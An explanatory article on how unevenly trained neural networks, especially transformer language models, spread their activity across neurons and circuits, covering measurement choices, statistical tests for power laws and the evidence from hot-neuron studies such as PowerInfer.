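# How unevenly trained neural networks distribute their computation, and whether a few circuits dominate

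## What could be concentrated in a neural network?

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. Researchers who examine trained networks often report that a small share of the internal parts accounts for most of the activity, or for most of the effect on the output. Some call this imbalance a power law, meaning that the size of the k-th largest item is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power, so a few items are very large and many are small. One might infer that a few learned procedures perform most of a network's computation.

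An ordinary neural network, called a dense network, spreads its arithmetic evenly because it multiplies with every weight in its layers for every piece of text. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) notes that transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, "spread FLOPs uniformly across input sequences". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A weight that makes no difference to the answer takes as much arithmetic as one the answer depends on. Any claim that such a network concentrates its resources must therefore be about some other quantity, and studies have used at least four.

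### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back. A final matrix converts the sum into a score for every token that could come next. Training lowers the loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

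A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head copies information from one position's residual stream to another's, in proportions that it recomputes for each text. The heads' outputs add up, so each head's contribution can be isolated.

The other block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes its older form as

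MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

Here x is the vector from the residual stream. The matrix W₁ maps it to a longer vector, the hidden layer. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, together with the incoming weights in its column of W₁ and the outgoing weights in its row of W₂. A typical MLP block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron's activation is the value of its coordinate on a given token, and the block's output is the sum over all neurons of each neuron's activation times its outgoing weights.

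Most current models use a different formula, SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a neuron's activation is now the product of two numbers, one of which gates the other. Shazeer found that the change improved predictions slightly, but offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The change makes active neurons harder to count. ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero, but Swish turns −3 into about −0.14 and −10 into about −0.0005. Researchers therefore have to choose how close to zero a SwiGLU neuron's activation must be to count as off.

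### Five things to count

*Arithmetic performed* is the number of operations that a part requires. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N weights outside its embedding tables, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Comparing positions inside attention takes additional operations, which increase with the length of the text but were a small share of the total in the models studied. Shazeer's ReLU baseline has 768 dimensions in the residual stream and 3,072 neurons per MLP block, so each neuron has 1,536 weights and requires 3,072 operations per token. If a neuron's activation is zero, the hardware still multiplies its outgoing weights by zero. Software can skip that step, and some architectures route each token past most of their weights, but a dense network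 normally does neither.

*Activation frequency* is the fraction of tokens on which a part is active. It depends on the threshold for counting a part as active, and the choice of threshold can bring in other quantities unnoticed. In *PowerInfer*, a system for running language models on home computers, Song, Mi and colleagues (2023) counted a ReLU neuron as inactive when its activation was zero. For SwiGLU models, they instead measured sparsity as the proportion of neurons that could be dropped with less than a 1 per cent effect on perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. The figures for the two kinds of model don't measure quite the same thing, because the SwiGLU figure depends on how the neurons affect the output.

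*Activation mass* is the sum of the absolute values of a part's activations over a dataset. For a single token, the corresponding measure is the smallest set of neurons that holds a given share of the total absolute activation. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to decide which neurons to keep.

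*Causal effect* is the change in the network's output or loss when someone removes or replaces the part. It can differ from activation mass because a neuron acts on the next layer only through its outgoing weights, so the same activation changes the output less when those weights are small. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) bases its measurements on this fact. Causal effect can also depend on which loss is measured. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) ranks neurons by the change in loss on rare tokens, and a ranking by the loss on common words could give a different order.

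A part's *share of the loss reduction* is the fraction of the total improvement in prediction credited to it. This measure suits research on why larger models predict better. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, some of which are needed more often than others. In the simplest version of such an account, a chunk's contribution is the number of times it is used multiplied by the reduction in loss at each use.

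An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. An MLP block has four neurons, A to D, and processes a dataset of five tokens. Each use of A lowers the loss by 0.1, of B by 0.2, of C by 0.05 and of D by 0.4.

| Neuron | Activations on tokens 1 to 5 | Length of outgoing weight vector | Arithmetic | Activation frequency | Activation mass | Causal effect | Share of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
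| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 25% | 100% | 5 | 0.4 | 25% |
| B | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| C | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 | 25% | 40% | 4 | 2.4 | 5% |
| D | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 25% | 60% | 3 | 1.2 | 60% |

The causal effect in the table is the average distance the block's output moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero. It equals the neuron's activation mass times the length of its outgoing weights, divided by the number of tokens, which is five. All four neurons use the same amount of arithmetic. A leads on frequency, B on mass, C on causal effect and D on loss reduction, and the order of the neurons is different in each of these four columns. C moves the output most but reduces the loss least. This happens when later layers make little use of the direction in which C moves the residual stream, or when C raises the score of a next token that was already almost certain.

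Ablation measures a part's causal effect by removing it, but a network has no natural state without neuron A, so researchers must choose a replacement for the neuron's activation. They may use zero, the neuron's average activation over the dataset, or its activation on some other text. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on every token, so setting it to its average changes nothing, and its measured effect drops from 0.4 to 0. Under the same procedure, the effect of B rises to 1.44 and that of D falls to 0.96, so B now ranks above D. Redundancy also complicates ablation, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one may leave the loss unchanged, while removing both raises it sharply. The effects of single ablations then add up to less than the joint effect, so calculating each part's share requires a rule for dividing the credit.

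### Few at a time, or the same few every time

On token 3 of the example, B holds 9 of the 11 units of activation, or 82 per cent. Over all five tokens it holds 9 of 21, or 43 per cent. These figures illustrate the difference between per-input sparsity and concentration across inputs. Per-input sparsity means that only a few parts are active, or needed, on any one input. Concentration across inputs means that the same few parts account for most of the activity or effect over a whole dataset.

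A layer can be sparse on each token without concentrating its activation in a few neurons, and it can concentrate its activation without being sparse. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and each fires on a different one of four tokens with an activation of 1. On each token, 75 per cent of the layer is silent, but the busiest neuron accounts for only a quarter of the total activation. If A instead fires alone on all four tokens, the layer is just as sparse on each token, but A accounts for all the activation. The average number of active neurons is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only that average can't be used to distinguish them. If all four neurons fire on every token, with activations of 97, 1, 1 and 1, no neuron is ever silent, but one accounts for 97 per cent of the total activation.

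### Units larger and smaller than neurons

The parts discussed so far have been neurons, but claims that a few parts dominate are usually about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a small one in transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, an early head has already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that the previous token was "Ada". A later head finds that position and copies "Lovelace" as the prediction. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that, for one grammatical behaviour, the sets of neurons accounting for a fixed share of the causal effect broadly became smaller over training. Results like these concern one behaviour at a time, so they don't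 show that a few circuits dominate the whole model, which could have ten thousand small circuits all in regular use.

Mechanism is the looser term, covering any candidate unit of learned computation that a decomposition method produces, whether or not it matches a neuron or attention head. Such units are useful because the parts of a network's architecture may not match the parts into which training has divided the work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, reports that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations appear to span several layers. But the method also determines how many units there are, so splitting one unit into five can raise or lower the top share (the fraction of a total that the largest parts hold).

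The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the network stores only their difference. A stored value of 1 means that feature one is present, −1 means feature two, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature appears independently on 1 per cent of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors, provided that the readout is nonlinear, as ReLU is; the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) hypothesises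 that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If that is right, the distribution of activity over neurons may be a poor guide to its distribution over features, because a neuron can be active often merely because it represents many rare features.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most common tool for separating such features. It is a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions from a dictionary, each scaled by one of those numbers. A direction with its activation is called a latent. Because the training objective rewards having few latents active at a time, per-input sparsity among latents comes from the method and is weak evidence about the network. Concentration across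 inputs is more informative, since the objective does not by itself require the same latents to recur. The rebuilt vectors also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The network also may not use a latent that people can interpret. Shi and colleagues place interpretability and use at different levels of a six-step scale, and showing use, the higher level, requires an intervention such as ablating the feature and watching the behaviour change.

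### The strong claim and two weaker ones

The strong form of the claim that a few circuits dominate is that the same few account for most of a network's causal effect across the whole range of its inputs. Song and colleagues make a version of this claim about neurons, describing a small subset that is "consistently activated across inputs". But their claim is about firing, and the table above shows that the neuron that fires most can be the one whose removal matters least.

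A weaker claim, that each input needs few parts of the network, already has good evidence. Liu and colleagues kept only the 30 per cent of neurons with the largest activations in each SwiGLU block, choosing them anew for every token, and perplexity rose by less than 3 per cent in most of the models they tested. This result doesn't support the strong claim, because the 30 per cent could be a different set for each token.

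The claim that use is merely uneven is weaker still. It would be surprising if this were false, because nothing in training pushes the neurons of an ordinary dense network towards equal shares. Use can also be uneven without a few neurons dominating. In a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock), *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused, leaving about 170 that took part in the computation. To support the strong claim, a study would have to identify a small set of parts on one body of text, then show by ablation that the same set accounts for most of the effect on quite different text.

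## How do you tell a power law from other uneven distributions?

A researcher can check whether a few parts hold most of a network's activity just by adding up the largest ones. Establishing that the activity follows a power law is much harder, because a power law describes the shape of the whole distribution, and many equally uneven distributions are not power laws.

### Describing an uneven distribution

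A rank plot shows each item's size against its rank, counting from the largest. The four neurons in the invented example have activation masses of 9, 5, 4 and 3, at ranks 1 to 4. The cumulative curve shows the running total of these masses as a share of the whole, which here rises from 43 to 67, 86 and 100 per cent. Economists draw such curves for incomes and call them Lorenz curves (Newman, 2005, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). A top share is a single point on the curve, such as the 43 per cent of the mass held by the top quarter of the neurons.

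Two other common measures reduce the whole list to one number. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two items picked at random, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all items are equal and approaches 1 when one item out of many accounts for the whole total. The participation ratio is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares. If k items are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k, so it works as an effective number of items. The four neurons have a Gini coefficient of 0.23 and a participation ratio of 3.4. For the layer with activations of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the figures are 0.72 and 1.06.

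### From a top share to an exponent

Under a power law, the item at rank k has size C × k⁻ˢ, where C is a constant and s is the rank exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(size) = log C − s log k, so the rank plot is a straight line with slope −s when both axes are logarithmic.

The Pareto distribution describes the same pattern by the fraction of items that are at least as large as some value x:

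P(size ≥ x) = (x / x_min)⁻ᵃ, for x ≥ x_min

Here x_min is the smallest size to which the law applies and a is the tail exponent. Among n items, a fraction k/n is at least as large as the item at rank k. Setting the left-hand side to k/n and solving for x gives x = x_min × (n/k)^(1/a), so s = 1/a. A larger a means a thinner tail and a more even distribution. Newman and many others report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, so a published exponent may be either a or a + 1.

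The top share follows from the rank curve. Let u be an item's position in the sorted list, from 0 for the largest to 1 for the smallest. Its size is x_min × u^(−1/a). Adding up the sizes from u = 0 to u = q gives x_min × q^(1−1/a) / (1 − 1/a), and the total is the same expression with q = 1. Dividing one by the other leaves

share held by the top fraction q = q^(1−1/a)

The formula holds only when a is above 1. Otherwise the total grows without limit as items are added, and the top share depends on the number of items. With s = 1, the classic form of Zipf's law for word frequencies, the top 1 per cent holds 53 per cent of the total when there are 10,000 items and 68 per cent when there are a million.

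For the familiar rule that 20 per cent of the items hold 80 per cent of the total, the formula gives a of about 1.16. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) states the same result as a density exponent of 2.16. Studies of neuron firing, including the PowerInfer work by Song and colleagues, often report what share of the neurons supplies 80 per cent of all activations. Reported shares include 17, 26 and 75 per cent, and a Pareto reading turns them into these exponents:

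| Neurons supplying 80% of activations | Tail exponent a | Rank exponent s | Implied share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.14 | 0.87 | 56% |
| 26% | 1.20 | 0.83 | 47% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 3% |

The last three columns assume a Pareto distribution. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities calculated from an assumed law may fit the data much worse than the law itself does when tested directly. One point on a cumulative curve doesn't determine the rest of the curve. The next table compares three distributions in which exactly 17 per cent of the neurons supply 80 per cent of activations. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. In the two-level distribution, 17 per cent of the neurons fire at one high rate and the rest at one low rate.

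| Distribution | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom half | Gini coefficient | Participation ratio, as a share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 56% | 8% | 0.78 | falls towards 0 as neurons are added |
| Lognormal | 30% | 4% | 0.80 | 4% |
| Two-level | 5% | 12% | 0.63 | 26% |

The top 1 per cent of neurons account for more than half of the activations in the Pareto case and a twentieth in the two-level case. The Pareto and lognormal cases have nearly the same Gini coefficient, although their top 1 per cent shares differ widely.

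A split near 80/20 isn't evidence of a power law either. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, shows that every continuous distribution has some p for which the top fraction p of items holds exactly 1 − p of the total. He predicts that p will be between about 0.15 and 0.26 for 100 to 100,000 items whose sizes fall exponentially with rank. Power laws tend to give smaller values of p.

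Activation frequency also has a ceiling, because a neuron can't fire on more than 100 per cent of tokens. Suppose the average neuron fires on 10 per cent of tokens and a is 1.14. Under a Pareto distribution, the busiest 0.7 per cent of neurons would then be above the ceiling and account for 53 per cent of all activations. The head of the real rank plot has to flatten, so a pure Pareto distribution can't fit these neurons, however well it matches the rest of the plot. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) uses Benoit Mandelbrot's older formula for word frequencies, C / (k + b)ˢ, which allows for a flat head. The offset b makes the first few ranks nearly level, and the straight line begins only where k is much larger than b.

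### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Many claims of a power law are based only on a rank plot or histogram that looks straight on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such axes.

Fitting a line by least squares gives a slope and an R², the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for, but neither is enough to show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, and lines fitted to histograms with equal-width bins gave estimates of 1.5 or less. Lines fitted to rank plots gave much closer estimates of 2.49 and 2.57, but their error bars were wrong because the usual error formula treats the points as independent,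 and neighbouring points on a cumulative plot share nearly all their data.

R² is high for almost any sorted list, because the sizes can only fall as the rank rises. For a large lognormal sample, a line through the whole rank plot has an R² of about 0.82, and a line through the top half has about 0.96. These values are the same for every lognormal, because changing the width only stretches the vertical axis. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) bases its claim of a power law on this kind of evidence. It ranks Llama 3.1's possible next tokens by probability on passages from *Hamlet*, and reports a mean R² of 0.923 over ranks 6 to 100,000. That is lower than the R² for the top half of a lognormal, so it doesn't identify the distribution, though an approximate power law may be enough for a compression algorithm.

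### The accepted test

Clauset and colleagues replaced the fitted line with a procedure that is now standard. It begins with the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. For n items above the cut-off x_min, it is

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

The estimate of a is one divided by the average of log(size/cut-off) over the items above the cut-off. If that average is 0.5, the estimate is 2. Its standard error is roughly a/√n, or 0.1 for 400 items.

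The cut-off has to come from the data too, because few real quantities follow a power law at small sizes. Setting it too low distorts the exponent by including items that don't follow the law, while setting it too high discards good data. Clauset and colleagues try each candidate cut-off, fit an exponent, and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. They keep the cut-off with the smallest distance. In their trials the method worked well with about 1,000 or more items above the cut-off.

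The fitted law may still describe the data badly, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. The researcher generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it, then repeats the whole fit on each one. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that lie further from their own fitted law than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets give p to two decimal places. Passing the test means little when data are scarce, because samples of 100 or fewer from lognormal and exponential distributions typically also passed.

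Finally, the researcher fits rival distributions to the same items and compares how probable each makes the data. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is positive if the power law does better and negative if the rival does. A second p-value gives the chance of a log ratio at least this far from zero if the two fits were equally good. When it is large, the researcher can't tell from the data which fits better. The usual rivals are the exponential, the lognormal, the stretched exponential and the truncated power law, which multiplies the power law by an exponential so that the largest items become rarer. The truncated form never fits worse than the pure one, because it includes it as a special case, so only an improvement too large for chance counts in its favour. It is an obvious rival to try for a quantity with a maximum, such as activation frequency.

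Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. Only one, the word counts in *Moby Dick*, was convincing, meaning that the power law fitted well and no rival was plausible. The comparison ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web requests, where the power law had already failed. The lognormal and the power law are so similar over realistic ranges that telling them apart takes an extremely large data set.

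### The precedent of scale-free networks

Network scientists study sets of linked nodes, such as web pages or proteins, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that degrees in three quite different networks followed a power law, and proposed that this pattern was universal. Many similar reports followed, and researchers called networks with this pattern scale-free. Research on neural networks is now following a similar course, with a striking plot, a simple mechanism and a claim of generality.

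Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran the full test on 928 networks. In 49 per cent they found no evidence of a power law, either direct or by comparison with other distributions. A power law was at least statistically plausible in 29 per cent, and 4 per cent met their strictest standard. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of networks and worse in 12 per cent, with the rest undecided. Even the exponential, which has a thin tail, fitted better in 41 per cent and worse in 33 per cent. The procedure slightly favoured the power law, because the other distributions had to fit the range of data where the power law fitted best. Many of the data sets contained several degree distributions, and when only one of them had to meet the strictest standard, the share that passed rose from 4 to 18 per cent.

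In the strongest reply, *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) dispute the definition, arguing that noisy real systems can't be expected to produce a pure power law. They allow the law to be multiplied by any function that changes slowly enough at large sizes, such as a logarithm. On this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined qualify. They acknowledge that no hypothesis test can tell whether a finite data set meets the wider definition, because it concerns the limit of infinitely large values. They instead require three estimators to agree on a rank exponent above 1/4, a threshold they call completely arbitrary. If the figure of 75 per cent of neurons is read as a Pareto distribution, its rank exponent is 0.22, which is below that threshold. Activation frequency can't meet even the wider definition, because it can't exceed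 1.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller random samples of their own nodes and concludes that many deviate from a power law only in the way their limited size would predict. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* reported that most network scientists accepted Broido and Clauset's statistics but disagreed about what they meant. Holme's commentary *Rare and everywhere* (2019) attributes this disagreement to whether a network is thought of as a finite object or as a process that could grow forever. Holme adds that he and most colleagues had come to care more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than about its exact form.

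That attitude suits some questions about neural networks. An engineer deciding which neurons to keep in fast memory can use the measured top share and ignore the exponent. Someone who wants to infer how training produced the pattern, or predict the top share in a larger model, needs the correct form of the distribution.

### Choices made before fitting

The same network can yield different distributions depending on what a researcher counts, and one such choice is the activation threshold. In the invented example, neuron A supplies 5 of the 11 activations when the threshold is zero. When it is 1.5, A and D never fire, and C supplies two of the three activations. In a SwiGLU block, almost no activation is exactly zero, so with a threshold of zero nearly every neuron would appear to fire equally often.

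The choice of which units to count matters as much. Suppose a block has 1,000 neurons that fire and 1,000 that never do, and 200 of the active neurons supply 80 per cent of activations. Those 200 are 20 per cent of the neurons if the researcher leaves out the silent ones and 10 per cent if the researcher includes them. Fits to the latents of a sparse autoencoder have the same problem, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

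A network's activations also have no fixed scale. In a ReLU block, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the block's function unchanged but makes the neuron's activation mass ten times larger. Rescaling neurons one at a time could give their masses almost any distribution, including a perfect power law. Rescaling does not change a neuron's activation frequency, measured with a threshold of zero, or the causal effect of setting the neuron to zero.

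The choice of basis, the set of directions along which a vector is measured, raises a similar problem. A vector that always points along one axis looks fully concentrated, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it is split equally between two coordinates. MLP neurons have a natural basis because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream's arithmetic has no such basis, so concentration measured there may depend on the choice of axes.

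A power law in how often neurons activate can come from the dataset alone, in which case it describes the text more than the network. If each neuron responded to a single word, activation frequencies would match word frequencies, the one case where Clauset and colleagues found convincing evidence of a power law.

Combining neurons from different layers can create unevenness that no single layer has. If every neuron in one layer fires on 50 per cent of tokens and every neuron in another layer of the same size fires on 2 per cent, the more active half of the combined neurons accounts for 96 per cent of activations. Mixing many exponential distributions with different averages can even produce a power-law tail, although no exponential distribution has one.

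### Tests on neural networks

No one appears to have published the full test on how often a network uses its neurons or circuits, though a study could easily be missed in so large a literature. The closest work is on weights. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared a power law with rival fits to the eigenvalues of weight matrices in five models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Most comparisons were inconclusive, and few favored the power law.

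*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) applies much of this method to the sizes of cascades among language-model agents. It reports a density exponent of 2.57, a cut-off of 104 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.020. The power law fit the data far better than the exponential and slightly better than the lognormal, but it could not be distinguished from a truncated power law. A power-law claim about neurons would be much easier to judge if it came with the same figures.

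*Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (Zhang and Sui, 2024) predicts that neurons' activation counts follow a power law with a density exponent between 0 and 1. It derives this from the assumption that the more often a neuron has fired, the more likely it is to fire on the next training example. An exponent that low is possible only if the counts have an upper limit. Even if confirmed, such a power law need not imply heavy concentration. At an exponent of 0.5, the busiest 20 per cent of neurons would supply 49 per cent of activations, well short of the 80 per cent in an 80/20 distribution.

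The standard procedure assumes that data points are independent, but the neurons in a layer all read the same residual stream, so their activations are correlated. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) shows that correlated data can lead researchers to reject a true law and to report error bars that are too small. Small samples are another obstacle. Shazeer's baseline has 3,072 neurons per block, so if the power law held only for the busiest tenth, about 307 neurons would lie above the cut-off. Pooling blocks would supply more neurons but risk the mixing effect described above. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has only 1,024 attention heads, probably too few to tell a power law from a lognormal.

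## Do a few neurons do most of the firing?

The PowerInfer study by Song and colleagues found that in some older language models, fewer than a fifth of the neurons account for 80 per cent of all activations. In a model that uses SwiGLU, as most current ones do, the firing was close to even. An uneven split makes it easier to run a large model on a home computer, whose graphics card is fast but has too little memory for the whole model. If the same neurons do most of the firing, the card can hold those, and the rest can stay in the slower main memory for the main processor to handle.

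### The PowerInfer measurements

Song and colleagues recorded neuron activations on about one million tokens of Wikipedia text. They ranked the neurons from most to least active and counted how many of the top ones it took to supply 80 per cent of all activations. They called these neurons hot and the rest cold. Their models were OPT-30B, a 2022 Meta model with 30 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA2-70B, one with SwiGLU and one with ReGLU, which is the same formula with ReLU in place of Swish.

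| Model | Activation function | Neurons supplying 80% of activations, one block | Neurons supplying 80% of activations, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 26% | 17% |
| LLaMA2-70B | ReGLU | 43% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-70B | SwiGLU | 69% | 75% |
| Perfectly even firing | any | 80% | 80% |

They also checked whether the hot neurons depend on the text. Across datasets that test knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, the busiest 20 per cent of neurons overlapped by more than 90 per cent. Two random fifths of a layer would share only 20 per cent of their neurons. This is good evidence that firing is concentrated in much the same neurons across inputs, at least in OPT-30B, the model they used as their example.

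They concluded from the overlap that the power law is "an intrinsic property of the model architecture". Their figures don't support this for language models in general. The two versions of LLaMA2-70B differ mainly in the activation function, yet the hot share is 26 per cent in one and 75 per cent in the other. At 75 per cent, firing is barely concentrated, since perfectly even firing would give 80 per cent. The power law is also unproven, because they inferred it from the cumulative curves without fitting a power law to them.

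Per-input sparsity limits how concentrated the firing can be. A neuron can fire at most once per token, so if the average neuron fires on a fraction f of tokens, supplying 80 per cent of activations takes at least 0.8 × f of the neurons. Song and colleagues found that 97 per cent of OPT-30B's neurons are silent on an average token, so f is 3 per cent and the minimum is 2.4 per cent. It actually takes 17 per cent of the neurons, seven times the minimum, so even in OPT-30B the set of active neurons must change a good deal from token to token.

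For SwiGLU, they report that LLaMA2-13B can run without 43 per cent of its neurons on an average token. If the 70B version is similar, f is 57 per cent and the minimum hot share is 46 per cent, so the hot share could not have been as low as OPT's. At 75 per cent, it is much closer to an even spread than to the minimum.

These estimates depend on the sparsity figure. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that only about 80 per cent of OPT-30B's neurons are inactive, which would raise the minimum to 16 per cent and imply an almost fixed set of active neurons. But they found that fewer than 1 per cent of neurons became active in the first 24 of the model's 48 layers. For the overall average to be 20 per cent, nearly 40 per cent of the neurons in the later layers would have to fire on each token.

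OPT-30B's early layers contain very few hot neurons, so the 17 per cent of neurons that are hot across the whole model amount to about a third of those in the later half. Part of the concentration in the whole model therefore comes from differences between layers.

### Hot neurons in other models

An appendix to *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about the memory that attention needs, describes a similar pattern in the MLP neurons of OPT-6.7B. On Wikipedia text, a few neurons fired on nearly every token and most fired rarely. Based on a plot, the paper calls this a power law. In OPT-2.7B, the pattern was visible after 4 per cent of training, and the positions of the busiest neurons changed only gradually after that. In OPT-1.3B, the busiest neurons on Wikipedia text were mostly also the busiest on the Penn Treebank and Amazon reviews.

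OPT-1.3B makes the results in *ReLU² Wins* (2024) harder to explain. Zhang, Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, ReGLU, SwiGLU and ReLU² (the square of ReLU's output). None of the four had clear hot neurons. All the models of about 7 billion weights that they examined had them, but only in some layers. In the lower layers of an OPT model of that size, the busiest fifth of neurons were "activated for more than 80% of the time". This probably means that they supplied more than 80 per cent of activations, since the figure comes from a cumulative curve.

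The researchers said they did not fully understand the difference and suggested that the smaller models might not be large enough. Size can't be the whole explanation if OPT-1.3B has hot neurons too. The training data and the definition of an active neuron also differed. Zhang, Song and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights and counted the neuron as active only if the resulting vector was longer than a threshold, whereas the usual definition counts every activation above zero. Under their definition, a neuron that fires on every token is still inactive if its output is always tiny, although the usual definition would class it as hot.

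### Neurons that never fire

Some of the unevenness comes from neurons that don't fire at all. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion weights on more than 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, court opinions, medical abstracts, mathematics and code. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on this text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

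Dead neurons alone can produce a low hot share. If 70 per cent of a block's neurons are dead and the rest all fire equally often, 24 per cent of the neurons supply 80 per cent of activations, which is close to the 26 per cent in the PowerInfer block. The same effect may contribute to the concentration that Zhang, Song and colleagues found in the lower layers of OPT, since those are the layers with dead neurons. In such a block, the low hot share mostly shows that the network has spare capacity.

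Voita and colleagues note that a dead neuron might respond to something too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Many of the living neurons in the early layers are very selective. The 66-billion-weight model has 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens. A neuron counts as a detector if it fires at least 95 per cent of the times its tokens appear and those tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations. One detector responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not.

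A detector's activation frequency reflects how common its tokens are and is little evidence of whether the neuron has a function. More than 80 per cent of the detectors write a vector to the residual stream that points away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current word to make room for a prediction of the next one. A neuron that reliably does this for one word can still be among the least active in its layer.

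Other neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model together cover all the positions, and some neurons elsewhere fire only on the first few tokens. A neuron of the latter kind would fire on a large share of the tokens in a dataset of short messages but a tiny share in a dataset of long documents.

### Do the same neurons stay hot?

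A neuron can fire at a stable average rate while its activity varies within a text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone*, studied this variation because it slowed down their system, which pairs a graphics card with memory modules that contain small processors. Like the PowerInfer team, they found that about 20 per cent of neurons, the "hot" ones, account for 80 per cent of the computation, so a hot neuron required on average 16 times as much computation as a cold one. For models that did not already use ReLU, they used versions in which ReLU replaced the original activation function.

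In LLaMA2-70B, however, about 52 per cent of the neurons that were initially hot changed their activity while the model was running. The system was 1.63 times slower with a fixed division into hot and cold neurons than with the best possible division, so it was designed to move neurons between the card and the modules as the model ran.

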